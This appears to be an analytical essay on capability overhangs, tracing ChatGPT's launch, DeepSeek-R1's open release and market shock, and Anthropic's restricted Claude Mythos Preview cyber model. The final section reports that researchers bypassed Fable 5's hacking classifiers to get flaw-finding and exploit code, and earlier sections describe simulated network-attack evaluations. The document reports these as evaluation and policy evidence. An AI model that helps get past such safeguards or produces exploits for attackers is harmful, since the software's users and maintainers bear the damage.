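Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, estimated how ChatGPT affected the number of posts on Stack Overflow, a site it competed with. Because activity there had been declining for years, they compared it with four forums on which ChatGPT should have had less effect: a Russian and a Chinese forum for programmers, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and two forums for mathematics, which the early ChatGPT was poor at. Relative to these, posting on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% within six months. The researchers consider this a lower limit because some people in Russia and China did get access.

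Experienced Stack Overflow users cut back on posting as much as beginners did, and the votes that posts received changed little, so the posts that disappeared were not mainly bad ones. Their loss matters beyond the site because other people can't find and reuse answers given in private ChatGPT conversations, as they can with answers on Stack Overflow.

Estimates of ChatGPT's effect on freelancers vary a good deal. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) studied freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, before and after the launch. They compared occupations that ChatGPT could affect strongly, such as copy-editing, with others. Freelancers in the exposed occupations got 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less, and those with excellent records did no better than the rest. In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and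 Zhu counted job advertisements on another large platform. Advertisements for writing and coding jobs fell by 21% compared with those for jobs that need more manual skill. Both studies may be right, because the first measures outcomes for freelancers who were already working and the second measures clients' demand for new work.

On 1 May 2023 Chegg, an American company that sells homework help by subscription, told investors that ChatGPT was slowing its growth in new customers. Its shares lost about 48% of their value the next day. There is no comparison group, and Chegg had already lost most of its 2021 peak value before ChatGPT existed. The fall lasted, and in October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its workforce, blaming AI and a loss of visitors from Google.

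These effects were large for a few businesses whose product was written answers and modest for most other people. They began within months of the launch, in places where users could switch to ChatGPT without needing permission from an employer or a ministry.

### Awareness, convenience and hidden capability

The first of the four questions, what was already public, has a fairly clear answer, because OpenAI was already selling access to the base models and had published the training method. MIT Technology Review described ChatGPT as an overnight sensation that rested on decades of research. How long OpenAI held the chatbot before releasing it is less certain. Schulman said that OpenAI had tested earlier versions with outsiders for a few months, while Turley thought that work on the product began only weeks before the launch. Either way, little unreleased capability can have built up in the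 chatbot itself.

People discovered that a computer could write a passable essay or working code for anyone who asked, for free. Most of this had been true for months. The institutional responses fit this reading, because they addressed how many people were now using the technology. Stack Overflow's moderators could have coped with a few generated answers a day, and the Garante's objections would also have applied to GPT-3. The study of Stack Overflow fits too, since its two programming comparison sites differ from Stack Overflow mainly in whether their users could access ChatGPT.

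Still, the contrast between capability and convenience can be overstated. People who can't get useful answers from a model do not, for practical purposes, have its capability, and dialogue training made useful answers much easier to get. Nobody at OpenAI had listed what the model was good for, and the early testers had not known what to ask. Finding out what it could do took a very large number of people. Kahn reports that in the first 24 hours a programmer had it correct his code, a dermatologist asked it medical questions and many students gave it their homework.

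The effect of a more open policy would have depended on which model was released. If OpenAI had released GPT-3.5 with a free chat page as soon as it could, in the spring of 2022, the same shock would probably have come half a year sooner. A free and well-publicised chatbot based on a weaker model in 2020 or 2021 might have split the adjustment into two steps. GPT-J and BLOOM did not test this, because they had neither the dialogue training nor the publicity.

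### The model that was out of view

GPT-4 is the strongest evidence on the other side. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, it finished training in August 2022, more than three months before the public first saw ChatGPT. OpenAI released it about seven months after training ended, on 14 March 2023 (Guzman 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*). All the institutions that reacted to ChatGPT in December and January were therefore responding to a model that OpenAI had already surpassed, and they could not know by how much.

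GPT-4's existence was less of a secret. VentureBeat's headline on the day of ChatGPT's launch mentioned rumours about it, and Kahn wrote in January that it was in testing and would probably appear that year. Microsoft began offering some users a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February, and confirmed in March that it had run on GPT-4 from the start. Some members of the public were therefore using the model after six months without being told what it was.

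OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-4*, said that the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 "can be subtle" in casual conversation and appears only when a task is complex enough. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated American bar exam, while GPT-3.5 scored in the bottom tenth. Critics have since argued that the choice of comparison group inflated GPT-4's ranking, but the gap between the two models was plainly large. If a law school had tested ChatGPT in December and concluded that it could not pass the school's exams, that conclusion would no longer have been true by March.

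Some of that improvement did not yet exist in August 2022, however. Before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI retrained it and had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour. It also used data from ChatGPT to make GPT-4 invent fewer facts, so part of the improvement depended on ChatGPT's users. The released version scored 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 on an internal test of factual accuracy. ChatGPT may also have lengthened the delay before GPT-4's release, since Forbes reported that work on GPT-4 "took a back seat" while OpenAI struggled to handle the number of users.

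Defenders of the argument from sudden discovery can reply that GPT-4 made the first shock worse, because it arrived 104 days after ChatGPT, before schools and firms had finished adjusting. Chegg's experience gives this some support. The company noticed no effect from ChatGPT on new customers at the start of the year, but saw students' interest in it rise sharply from March. Also in March, the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training anything stronger than GPT-4 for six months. Thousands of people, including prominent researchers, signed it.

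But Stack Overflow, Google and New York's schools acted before GPT-4 was released, so it cannot explain what they did. At first, only subscribers who paid $20 a month could use GPT-4 in ChatGPT, and people with free accounts mostly stayed on GPT-3.5 until May 2024. Many of the students Chegg lost must have been using GPT-3.5, which they may have discovered late. GPT-4 probably deepened the alarm among researchers and politicians more than it changed what most people did.

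It is also unclear whether releasing GPT-4 sooner would have been less disruptive. OpenAI had asked forecasters with good track records how the way it released GPT-4 would affect competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would slow the race, as would a quieter announcement. OpenAI wrote that it had spent six months on safety work partly out of concern about such a race, but it did not disclose how much weight it gave the forecasts. Delaying a release to slow the race conflicts with keeping the public close to the best model.

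If OpenAI had put GPT-4 on a free chat page in August 2022, most people's first conversation with a language model would have been with one considerably stronger than ChatGPT. OpenAI held GPT-4 back and released the weaker chatbot first, so the public saw the advance in two steps when it might have seen it in one. The bets OpenAI's staff made on ChatGPT's first-week user numbers suggest that this was mostly luck.

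## The release of DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a small Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, published the weights of R1, a model about as good as the best that OpenAI was selling, though not better. A week later Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies use, lost more market value in one day than any company before it. R1 is an awkward case for the view that open models below the frontier prevent shocks.

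### From the preview to the sell-off

In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview, a new kind of model that reasoned at length before answering. OpenAI charged for it and showed users only a summary of the reasoning. On 20 November DeepSeek put a similar model, R1-Lite-Preview, on its website. It was free up to a daily limit, and users could read the whole chain of reasoning. DeepSeek claimed scores close to o1-preview's in mathematics and promised to publish weights later, but few people outside the field noticed the release.

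In the last week of December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose open model that answers without long reasoning. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost of training it at $5.576 million. It also mentioned that DeepSeek had improved V3 with the output of a model from an "R1 series". An attentive reader could therefore have known before New Year that DeepSeek trained its models cheaply and had a stronger reasoning model internally.

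DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, with open weights under the MIT licence and a paper on the method. People could use it free in DeepSeek's app, and programmers could pay for it by the token. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the price as $2.19 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for o1-preview.

Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, reports that Google searches for DeepSeek in the United States jumped on the day of the release and kept climbing until 28 January. On Sunday 26 January, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The next day, Nvidia's shares fell by 17%. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) puts the loss at roughly $590 billion, and Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, called it the largest one-day loss for any company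 in American history.

Nvidia's shares rose by about 9% the next day, and by 20 February they were within 2% of their price before the fall. They dropped again in the spring, when American tariffs pulled down much of the market, and did not rise clearly above the earlier price until June. The loss to Nvidia's shareholders lasted three weeks or almost five months, depending on how much of the later decline one attributes to DeepSeek.

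### What the training figures cover

The $5.6 million that many news reports gave as the cost of R1 was the cost of V3. DeepSeek did not publish a figure for R1 until September 2025, when a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. Both figures assume a rental price of $2 for each hour on an Nvidia H800, a chip with slower connections that Nvidia designed for China to comply with American export controls.

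| Stage | H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training on text | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer documents | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: training as a chatbot | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating example answers for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The R1 stages cost $294,000 in total, but R1 was built on the V3 base model, so a fairer total is about $5.9 million. That total covers only the runs that produced the published models. It excludes earlier research and trial runs for V3 and preparatory experiments on a smaller model for R1. It also excludes salaries and, because it is based on rental prices, what DeepSeek had paid for its own chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated at the end of January that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over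 its history.

DeepSeek reported these numbers itself, and nobody can verify a training cost by inspecting a model's weights. But the V3 figure is plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas to V3's size and training data and predicts about 2.5 million chip hours, close to the 2.8 million DeepSeek reported. V3 needs comparatively little computation because it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a fraction of the model for each token, in this case 37 billion of 671 billion parameters.

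V3 was still cheap by the standards of the time. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open model of similar or lower quality, took 30.84 million hours on better chips, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out. This comparison is reasonable because both figures are for a final training run. Many people instead compared $5.6 million with the tens of billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which are also used to serve customers and run experiments.

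Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued two days after the sell-off that V3 was roughly in line with the usual decline in costs. He disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Amodei had an interest in playing down a competitor. But if he was right, training a leading model already cost much less than many investors believed, and American companies had not told them.

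### Rewarding correct answers

DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes a fairly simple method. DeepSeek gave the V3 base model problems whose answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming, without showing it how to reason. The model wrote sixteen attempts at each problem. An attempt earned a reward if the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests, with a further reward for using the required format.

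The training then made the better attempts more likely. The score *A* of an attempt with reward *r* depends on how the other attempts at the same problem turned out:

*A* = (*r* − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the sixteen attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem. Because this method scores attempts against one another, DeepSeek does not need to train a second large model to judge them.

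R1-Zero, the model this process produced, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. During training, its answers grew longer and it rechecked its own steps more often. But the answers were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek therefore added thousands of readable examples, a second round of training on about 800,000 selected answers, and more reinforcement learning.

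DeepSeek also used those 800,000 answers to retrain six smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. In this process, called distillation, a weaker model learns to imitate a stronger one. The smallest model has 1.5 billion parameters and runs on an ordinary laptop.

DeepSeek concluded that the base model already had considerable potential for reasoning, and that training mostly brought it out. The short training time supports that view, since the runs for R1-Zero and R1 together occupied 512 chips for less than twelve days. If so, people who downloaded V3 in December had a model with a large capability they did not know how to elicit. This is a capability overhang of the elicitation kind, and DeepSeek closed it by publishing the recipe. Other groups confirmed that the method works. On 24 January, researchers at Berkeley reported reproducing the effect in a small model, on a simple number game,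 for about $30.

On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the output of OpenAI's models without permission, but published no proof at the time. DeepSeek said in the later version of its paper that V3's training text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. It said it had not deliberately added such text in the final phase of V3's main training. If V3 benefited a lot from other companies' models, the real cost of developing R1 was higher than the table suggests, and a company starting from nothing would find the result harder to repeat.

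### Level with o1, behind o3

The next table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly on the first attempt. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 71.5 | 75.7 |

R1's lead over o1 on AIME 2024 is a fifth of one question, since the test has only thirty. R1 was four points behind o1 on science and scored 30.1% on a test of obscure facts, compared with 47.0% for o1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had difficulty getting access to o1 from China, so the testing conditions may have differed. In blind comparisons by users of the website Chatbot Arena, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model on 24 January, after an adjustment for style.

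R1 had therefore caught up with the best hosted models but not passed them. OpenAI had a stronger model, o3, that it had not yet released. It had announced o3 on 20 December, reporting 96.7% on the same mathematics competition and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, so the public already knew of a better model when R1 came out.

People learned from R1's release in January that a model of this quality could be cheap, that a Chinese company could build one despite export controls, and that others could repeat the method. The release showed little new about what AI could do. For the many people who had never paid for o1, though, R1 was the first reasoning model they had used and the first whose reasoning they could read.

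### Why investors took a month

Nvidia's shares closed at a record high on 6 January, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published V3's training cost. On 23 January, three days after R1's release, they were still higher than they had been before the release. The holidays may explain why analysts missed a technical report in late December, but they do not explain why analysts were still calm in the third week of January.

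Perhaps V3 did not seem important enough to investors. It competed with GPT-4o, a model from the previous spring, whereas R1 competed with o1, which OpenAI had fully released only in December. Matching an older model at low cost is much less alarming to a chip company's shareholders than matching a recent one. This is a good reason for investors to have cared more about R1, but it doesn't explain why Nvidia's shares rose in the first three days after R1 came out.

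Attention better explains the delay. Taboga dates the market reaction to 24–27 January, after outsiders had analysed the model and the first figures on its popularity had come out. OpenAI and its partners had announced a $500 billion data centre project on 21 January, and on 24 January Meta said it would invest $60–65 billion in 2025. These plans made $5.6 million look even smaller. The DeepSeek app then reached the top of the download chart over the weekend. An investor who had understood the V3 report in December had little reason to sell until other investors were likely to understand it too, and by Monday morning they all knew about DeepSeek.

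Studies of share prices help to establish what investors thought they had learned. These are Taboga's figures for the change between the closing prices on Friday 24 and Monday 27 January:

| Share or index | Change |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% |
| SOX (American-listed semiconductor companies) | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
| Amazon | +0.2% |
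| Meta | +1.9% |

The losses were largest among companies that supply computing hardware, and Meta's shares didn't fall. This suggests that investors expected AI to need fewer chips, not that they feared China was overtaking American AI in general. Taboga warns that these are raw price changes during an earnings season, so they don't isolate DeepSeek's effect.

Zhao made a more careful attempt in a preliminary paper by subtracting the returns expected from general market movements between 21 and 28 January. After this adjustment, AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost 4.6% on average. Zhao also sorted other American firms by how often their managers had talked about generative AI in conference calls in 2023 and 2024. The firms that talked about it more gained 1.2% relative to the rest and kept this gain over the following month. DeepSeek was good news for these firms because they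 could expect to pay less for AI or run it on their own computers.

Neither study examines prices in late December, so the V3 report may have had a small effect of its own. A study of those days would be easy and would show how much of the news investors had already absorbed.

Investors seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion about chips. Only a day after the selloff, Confino (2025), in *Wall Street defiant after brutal tech selloff*, reported the view that the reaction was overdone. According to Taboga, Nvidia's revenue then grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. He attributes this to people using more AI as it became cheaper, and to reasoning models needing more tokens for each task. Nobody knows what Nvidia would have earned without R1, but the collapse in demand that some shareholders feared did not happen.

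### Bans on DeepSeek

Governments reacted within days. The US Navy told its personnel not to use DeepSeek on 24 January, before the market fell. Italy's data protection authority, which had acted against ChatGPT in 2023, asked DeepSeek on 28 January what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan told government agencies not to use the service on 31 January, and Australia removed DeepSeek's products from federal government systems on 4 February.

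Several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek on their computers in early February, and the company withdrew its app from the country's app stores on 15 February while the privacy regulator investigated. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including the text they typed, abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed on 28 April, after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. In Italy's dispute with OpenAI, the regulator also won changes before the service returned.

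In the United States, NASA and parts of the Defense Department blocked the service. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) criticises proposals in Congress that went further and would have made it a crime even to download certain open models. None became law. Taboga notes that a later bill to keep federal agencies from using AI from hostile countries had not passed by August 2026.

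Almost all of these measures were about a Chinese company receiving data from officials or citizens. Governments would have had the same worry about a closed DeepSeek app, and they had already banned TikTok from official devices for similar reasons. With open weights, a ministry can avoid the problem by running the model on its own machines and sending nothing to China. Microsoft began offering R1 from its own data centres on 29 January. The bans show that institutions reacted quickly to DeepSeek's popularity, but they are poor evidence that publishing the weights did harm.

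### What competitors did

Sam Altman praised R1 on the day of the sell-off, particularly for its price, and promised that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". It is hard to identify a release that OpenAI brought forward. OpenAI had said in December that it planned to launch o3-mini around the end of January, and it did so on 31 January, although *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025) describes the release as a response to DeepSeek.

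The terms of OpenAI's o3-mini release are more telling. OpenAI gave the model to people with free accounts, who had not had a reasoning model before, and charged programmers about twice R1's price but far less than o1's. A week later, it began showing users a more detailed version of the model's reasoning. OpenAI may have already planned the free access and low price, but the change to the visible reasoning looks like a concession to DeepSeek. One promise by Altman cannot establish whether competition generally shortens holding times.

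On 31 January Altman also said OpenAI had been on "the wrong side of history" about open models. In March the company announced it would publish one, and after two postponements it released two GPT-OSS models on 5 August 2025, its first open language models since GPT-2. According to AI Frontiers, OpenAI approved the release partly because the models were weaker than its closed ones, including GPT-5, which it launched two days later. This is very nearly the policy of keeping open models a step behind the frontier, and OpenAI adopted it at least partly because of Chinese competition.

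Google released the first of its Gemma models, which Taboga also counts among the American responses, in February 2024, so R1 cannot have prompted the series. Meta had been the main American supporter of open models, but by August 2025 it had delayed its largest one and suggested that it might keep later systems closed.

### A shock from an open model

DeepSeek released R1 openly, and the model was no better than a product already on sale, yet a record fall in a share price and bans on several continents followed. If open models below the frontier prepare institutions for what comes next, R1 should have made things calmer.

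Supporters of open release can reply that R1 revealed an overhang that other companies had kept hidden. OpenAI concealed o1's reasoning and did not publish its training method, and Anthropic gave a rough figure for its training costs only after the sell-off. On this view, earlier secrecy caused the shock, which would have been larger if the information had come out a year later, after companies had invested even more. The reply is convincing about cost and method but less convincing about capability, since anyone with $20 could already use o1.

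The episode also supports the case for disclosure at least as much as the case for open weights. Investors reacted to DeepSeek's stated training cost and its prices, which a company can publish without releasing a model's weights. The weights did let outsiders see how large R1 was, run it themselves and confirm that it was cheap to operate, but they still had to take DeepSeek's word for the training cost.

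The months before the release are a harder problem for supporters, because publishing in small steps does little for institutions that aren't following them. DeepSeek's progress had been public and gradual. Its V2 model started a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024, and the company previewed R1 and released V3 before the end of the year. Chinese competitors and AI researchers paid attention, but American investors mostly didn't, much as schools had ignored the open models before ChatGPT, so they learned of the accumulated progress all at once.

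Not every open release below the frontier causes a shock. Nothing similar happened when OpenAI published GPT-OSS, but OpenAI was a familiar company and there was no surprising news about costs. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open model close to the frontier, and Taboga found that the S&P 500 again lost 1.5%. Nvidia fell by only 4.6% this time, and the largest loser in his comparison was Zhipu, a rival Chinese developer, which lost 35.1%. Investors may have learned from R1 that cheap models don't ruin chip makers, but the evidence for this is weak, because Moonshot did not claim to have trained K3 cheaply and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran also affected prices that week.

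R1's practical use was modest compared with the reaction to it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (SemiAnalysis, August 2026), Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". By contrast, they consider the open models of summer 2026 capable of much of the programming work that companies pay Anthropic for.

This is probably too sweeping. Zhao asked Chinese listed companies on two investor websites whether they used DeepSeek, and of the 925 that answered, 23.2% said they had already deployed it and another 31.6% said they planned to. Companies had an incentive to tell investors yes while DeepSeek was fashionable, and some may have meant V3 or an unsuccessful trial. Still, at least some of them very likely got useful work out of R1. American firms that had talked a lot about AI were also more likely than others to build DeepSeek's models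 into the code they published. Neither source measures how much this use was worth.

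## Claude Mythos Preview and the decision to withhold it, 2026

Claude Mythos Preview comes closer than ChatGPT or DeepSeek-R1 to the hidden capability that people fear. Anthropic built a model that was unusually good at attacking computer systems, used it internally for six weeks, then announced it but refused almost everyone access. The public knew that a gap existed and roughly how large it was, but could not try the model. The case therefore gives some evidence on whether institutions will prepare for a capability they have only read about.

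### From internal use to the announcement

Anthropic gave its own staff an early version of the model on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it behaved as intended. Outsiders learned of it by accident. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files where anyone could search them. One was a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, in which Anthropic described the model as far ahead of every other in cybersecurity. The draft included a plan to let defenders use the model first, so Anthropic had settled on a restricted release before the press knew about the model. The company confirmed that the model existed and that a few customers were testing it.

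Neas wrote in *Claude Mythos*, a personal blog post, that cybersecurity companies lost billions of dollars in market value within 48 hours of the leak. This is weak evidence of a shock, because a few billion is not much for a whole industry and the figure doesn't separate the effect of the leak from that of other news.

Anthropic announced the model on 7 April and did not plan to release it generally. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the terms on which others could use it. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would search for flaws in the software they depend on. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to groups that look after open-source software. It was trying to create an adaptation buffer.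 It expected similar abilities to spread before long and wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible before then.

It was public well before this that AI models were becoming more capable in cybersecurity. In February OpenAI had released the first model it classed as highly capable in cybersecurity, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could find previously unknown flaws in working software. Anthropic had also reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group used its Claude Code tool to attack about 30 organisations. In March and April people learned how much more capable the next model was.

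### Evidence of what the model could do

An attacker has to find a flaw in a program and then write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was much better at both than earlier models. It said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

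The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model independently. Its main test simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. In May AISI published results for a newer version in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* It finished the same test in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done.

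With ten attempts per version, the difference between three and six could easily be chance, though the second network showed a difference in the same direction. The simulations were also easier than most real targets. AISI had given the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

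OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 also finished the first network in 3 of 10 attempts, and some people concluded that Mythos Preview was nothing special. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) traced part of the disagreement to the two versions of Mythos Preview. Early tests used an internal version that was close to GPT-5.5, while Glasswing partners had received a stronger one. AISI's first published result therefore understated the capabilities of the partners' version.

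Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on writing exploits, and estimated that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It was much less sure about the models' ability to find flaws. Companies found far more flaws after April, but they also spent far more money looking. A start-up called AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already searched, it found one confirmed flaw of low severity.

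The security expert Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he also rejected the common belief that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's evidence gives some support to his view on finding flaws but none to a similar view on exploiting them, and an attacker needs to do both.

Responding to the charge that Anthropic was seeking publicity, an opinion piece in Mint argued that the revenue Anthropic gave up suggests it believed its own warning. The piece added that Anthropic could be sincere and still benefit from the attention. However, Anthropic may not have been able to sell much of the model in April anyway, which weakens the revenue argument. According to Nolan, the leaked draft described the model as expensive to run and not yet ready for general release.

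### Bank chiefs and other early reactions

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of large American banks to the Treasury. Bloomberg Law's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reports that Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about the risks from Mythos and similar models and were taking precautions. OODA Loop's *Powell, Bessent discussed Anthropic’s Mythos AI cyber threat with major U.S. banks* lists the chiefs of Bank of America, Citigroup, Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Wells Fargo as attending.

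The bankers were already in Washington before the meeting, which press reports called urgent. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said so when he confirmed the meeting, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Anthropic had also been discussing the model with officials beforehand. A meeting like this is a fairly small change in behaviour, and probably a sensible one.

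In Britain, AISI used its April results to urge organisations to take basic security measures, such as installing updates promptly and controlling who can log in. The National Cyber Security Centre published advice on using AI to find flaws. Software companies changed their practices more visibly. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws publicly disclosed by 21 notable organisations using Mythos Preview, and found 142% more than the 2025 baseline in April and 262% more in May.

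Those organisations had the model, so their response doesn't show what a description alone can achieve. There is a little evidence from organisations without it. In an update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the programme had led many of them to work on their own code with models on general sale. Anthropic gave no number, and it had an interest in making the claim. By contrast, schools and regulators did very little about language models until large numbers of people were using ChatGPT. If Anthropic is right, the most likely reason for the difference is that banks and software companies already employ people to act on warnings about security flaws, and those people can check a reported flaw without seeing the model that found it. A school that read a description of ChatGPT in October 2022 would have had no such staff and nothing to check. Disclosure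 may therefore work best in fields that already have professionals who can act on it.

### What Glasswing partners fixed

Anthropic also gave the programme's first results in its update of 22 May. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software. Anthropic did not say how many they had fixed in total, but some partners had clearly made progress. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Palo Alto Networks put out a release with more than five times its usual number of fixes.

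Progress was much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic itself used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 of these projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them serious. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic, checked 1,752 of the flaws rated serious. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the rating. If the rest are similar, the scan found almost 3,900 serious flaws.

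Somebody then has to write up, report and repair each flaw. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described the same backlog, counting flaws of every severity. About five months after the launch, security analyst Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings.

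| Source of the count | Flaws counted | Reported to maintainers | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 22 May | Serious only | 530 | 75 |
| Cloud Security Alliance, June | All | 1,596 | 97 |
| Garrity, about five months in | All in the ledger, less withdrawn reports | 2,298 | 202 |

Garrity emphasised a harsher figure, that Anthropic's ledger showed fixes for only 0.8% of its 26,153 findings. But most of those findings had never reached a maintainer who could fix them. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the flaws they had heard about. The true share may be twice that, because Anthropic rarely updated the ledger and its own dashboard showed 421 fixes. Garrity also found that maintainers rated 51.3% of the flaws as serious, while Claude had rated 91.5% of the same flaws as serious. The backlog is real by any of these counts, but somewhat less alarming than the first announcements implied.

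Wider access could have helped even though finding flaws was no longer the bottleneck, because companies that scan their own code can repair it without waiting for a volunteer. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic security product used Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Giving more organisations access to Mythos Preview would have uncovered more flaws, but it would also have given more people a reason to fix them.

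Many organisations with a strong interest in the results had no access at first. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) acknowledged that the first group included few organisations from power, water, healthcare, communications or hardware. On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. It thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need the best tools available, and that many other companies would have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. With about 200 members, Glasswing could reach the rest only through the software they bought or downloaded.

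### The release and suspension of Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released a stronger model to the public as Claude Fable 5 and, with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect and block requests related to hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer harmful ones would get through. The public could now use a Mythos-class model for almost everything except cybersecurity, 105 days after Anthropic's staff had started using Mythos Preview.

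A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It had doubled the staff working on the problem in the month before the launch, so it may have finished the safeguards in time. But anyone planning around the 2 June statement would have expected a longer wait, which shows that people who know a model exists don't necessarily know when they will have to deal with it.

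Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On 12 June the US Commerce Department applied export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Its directive barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

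The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the technique was narrow and that other public models could do the same. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports Anthropic's later tests, in which Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws. Every model tested could write the demonstration, including Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line.

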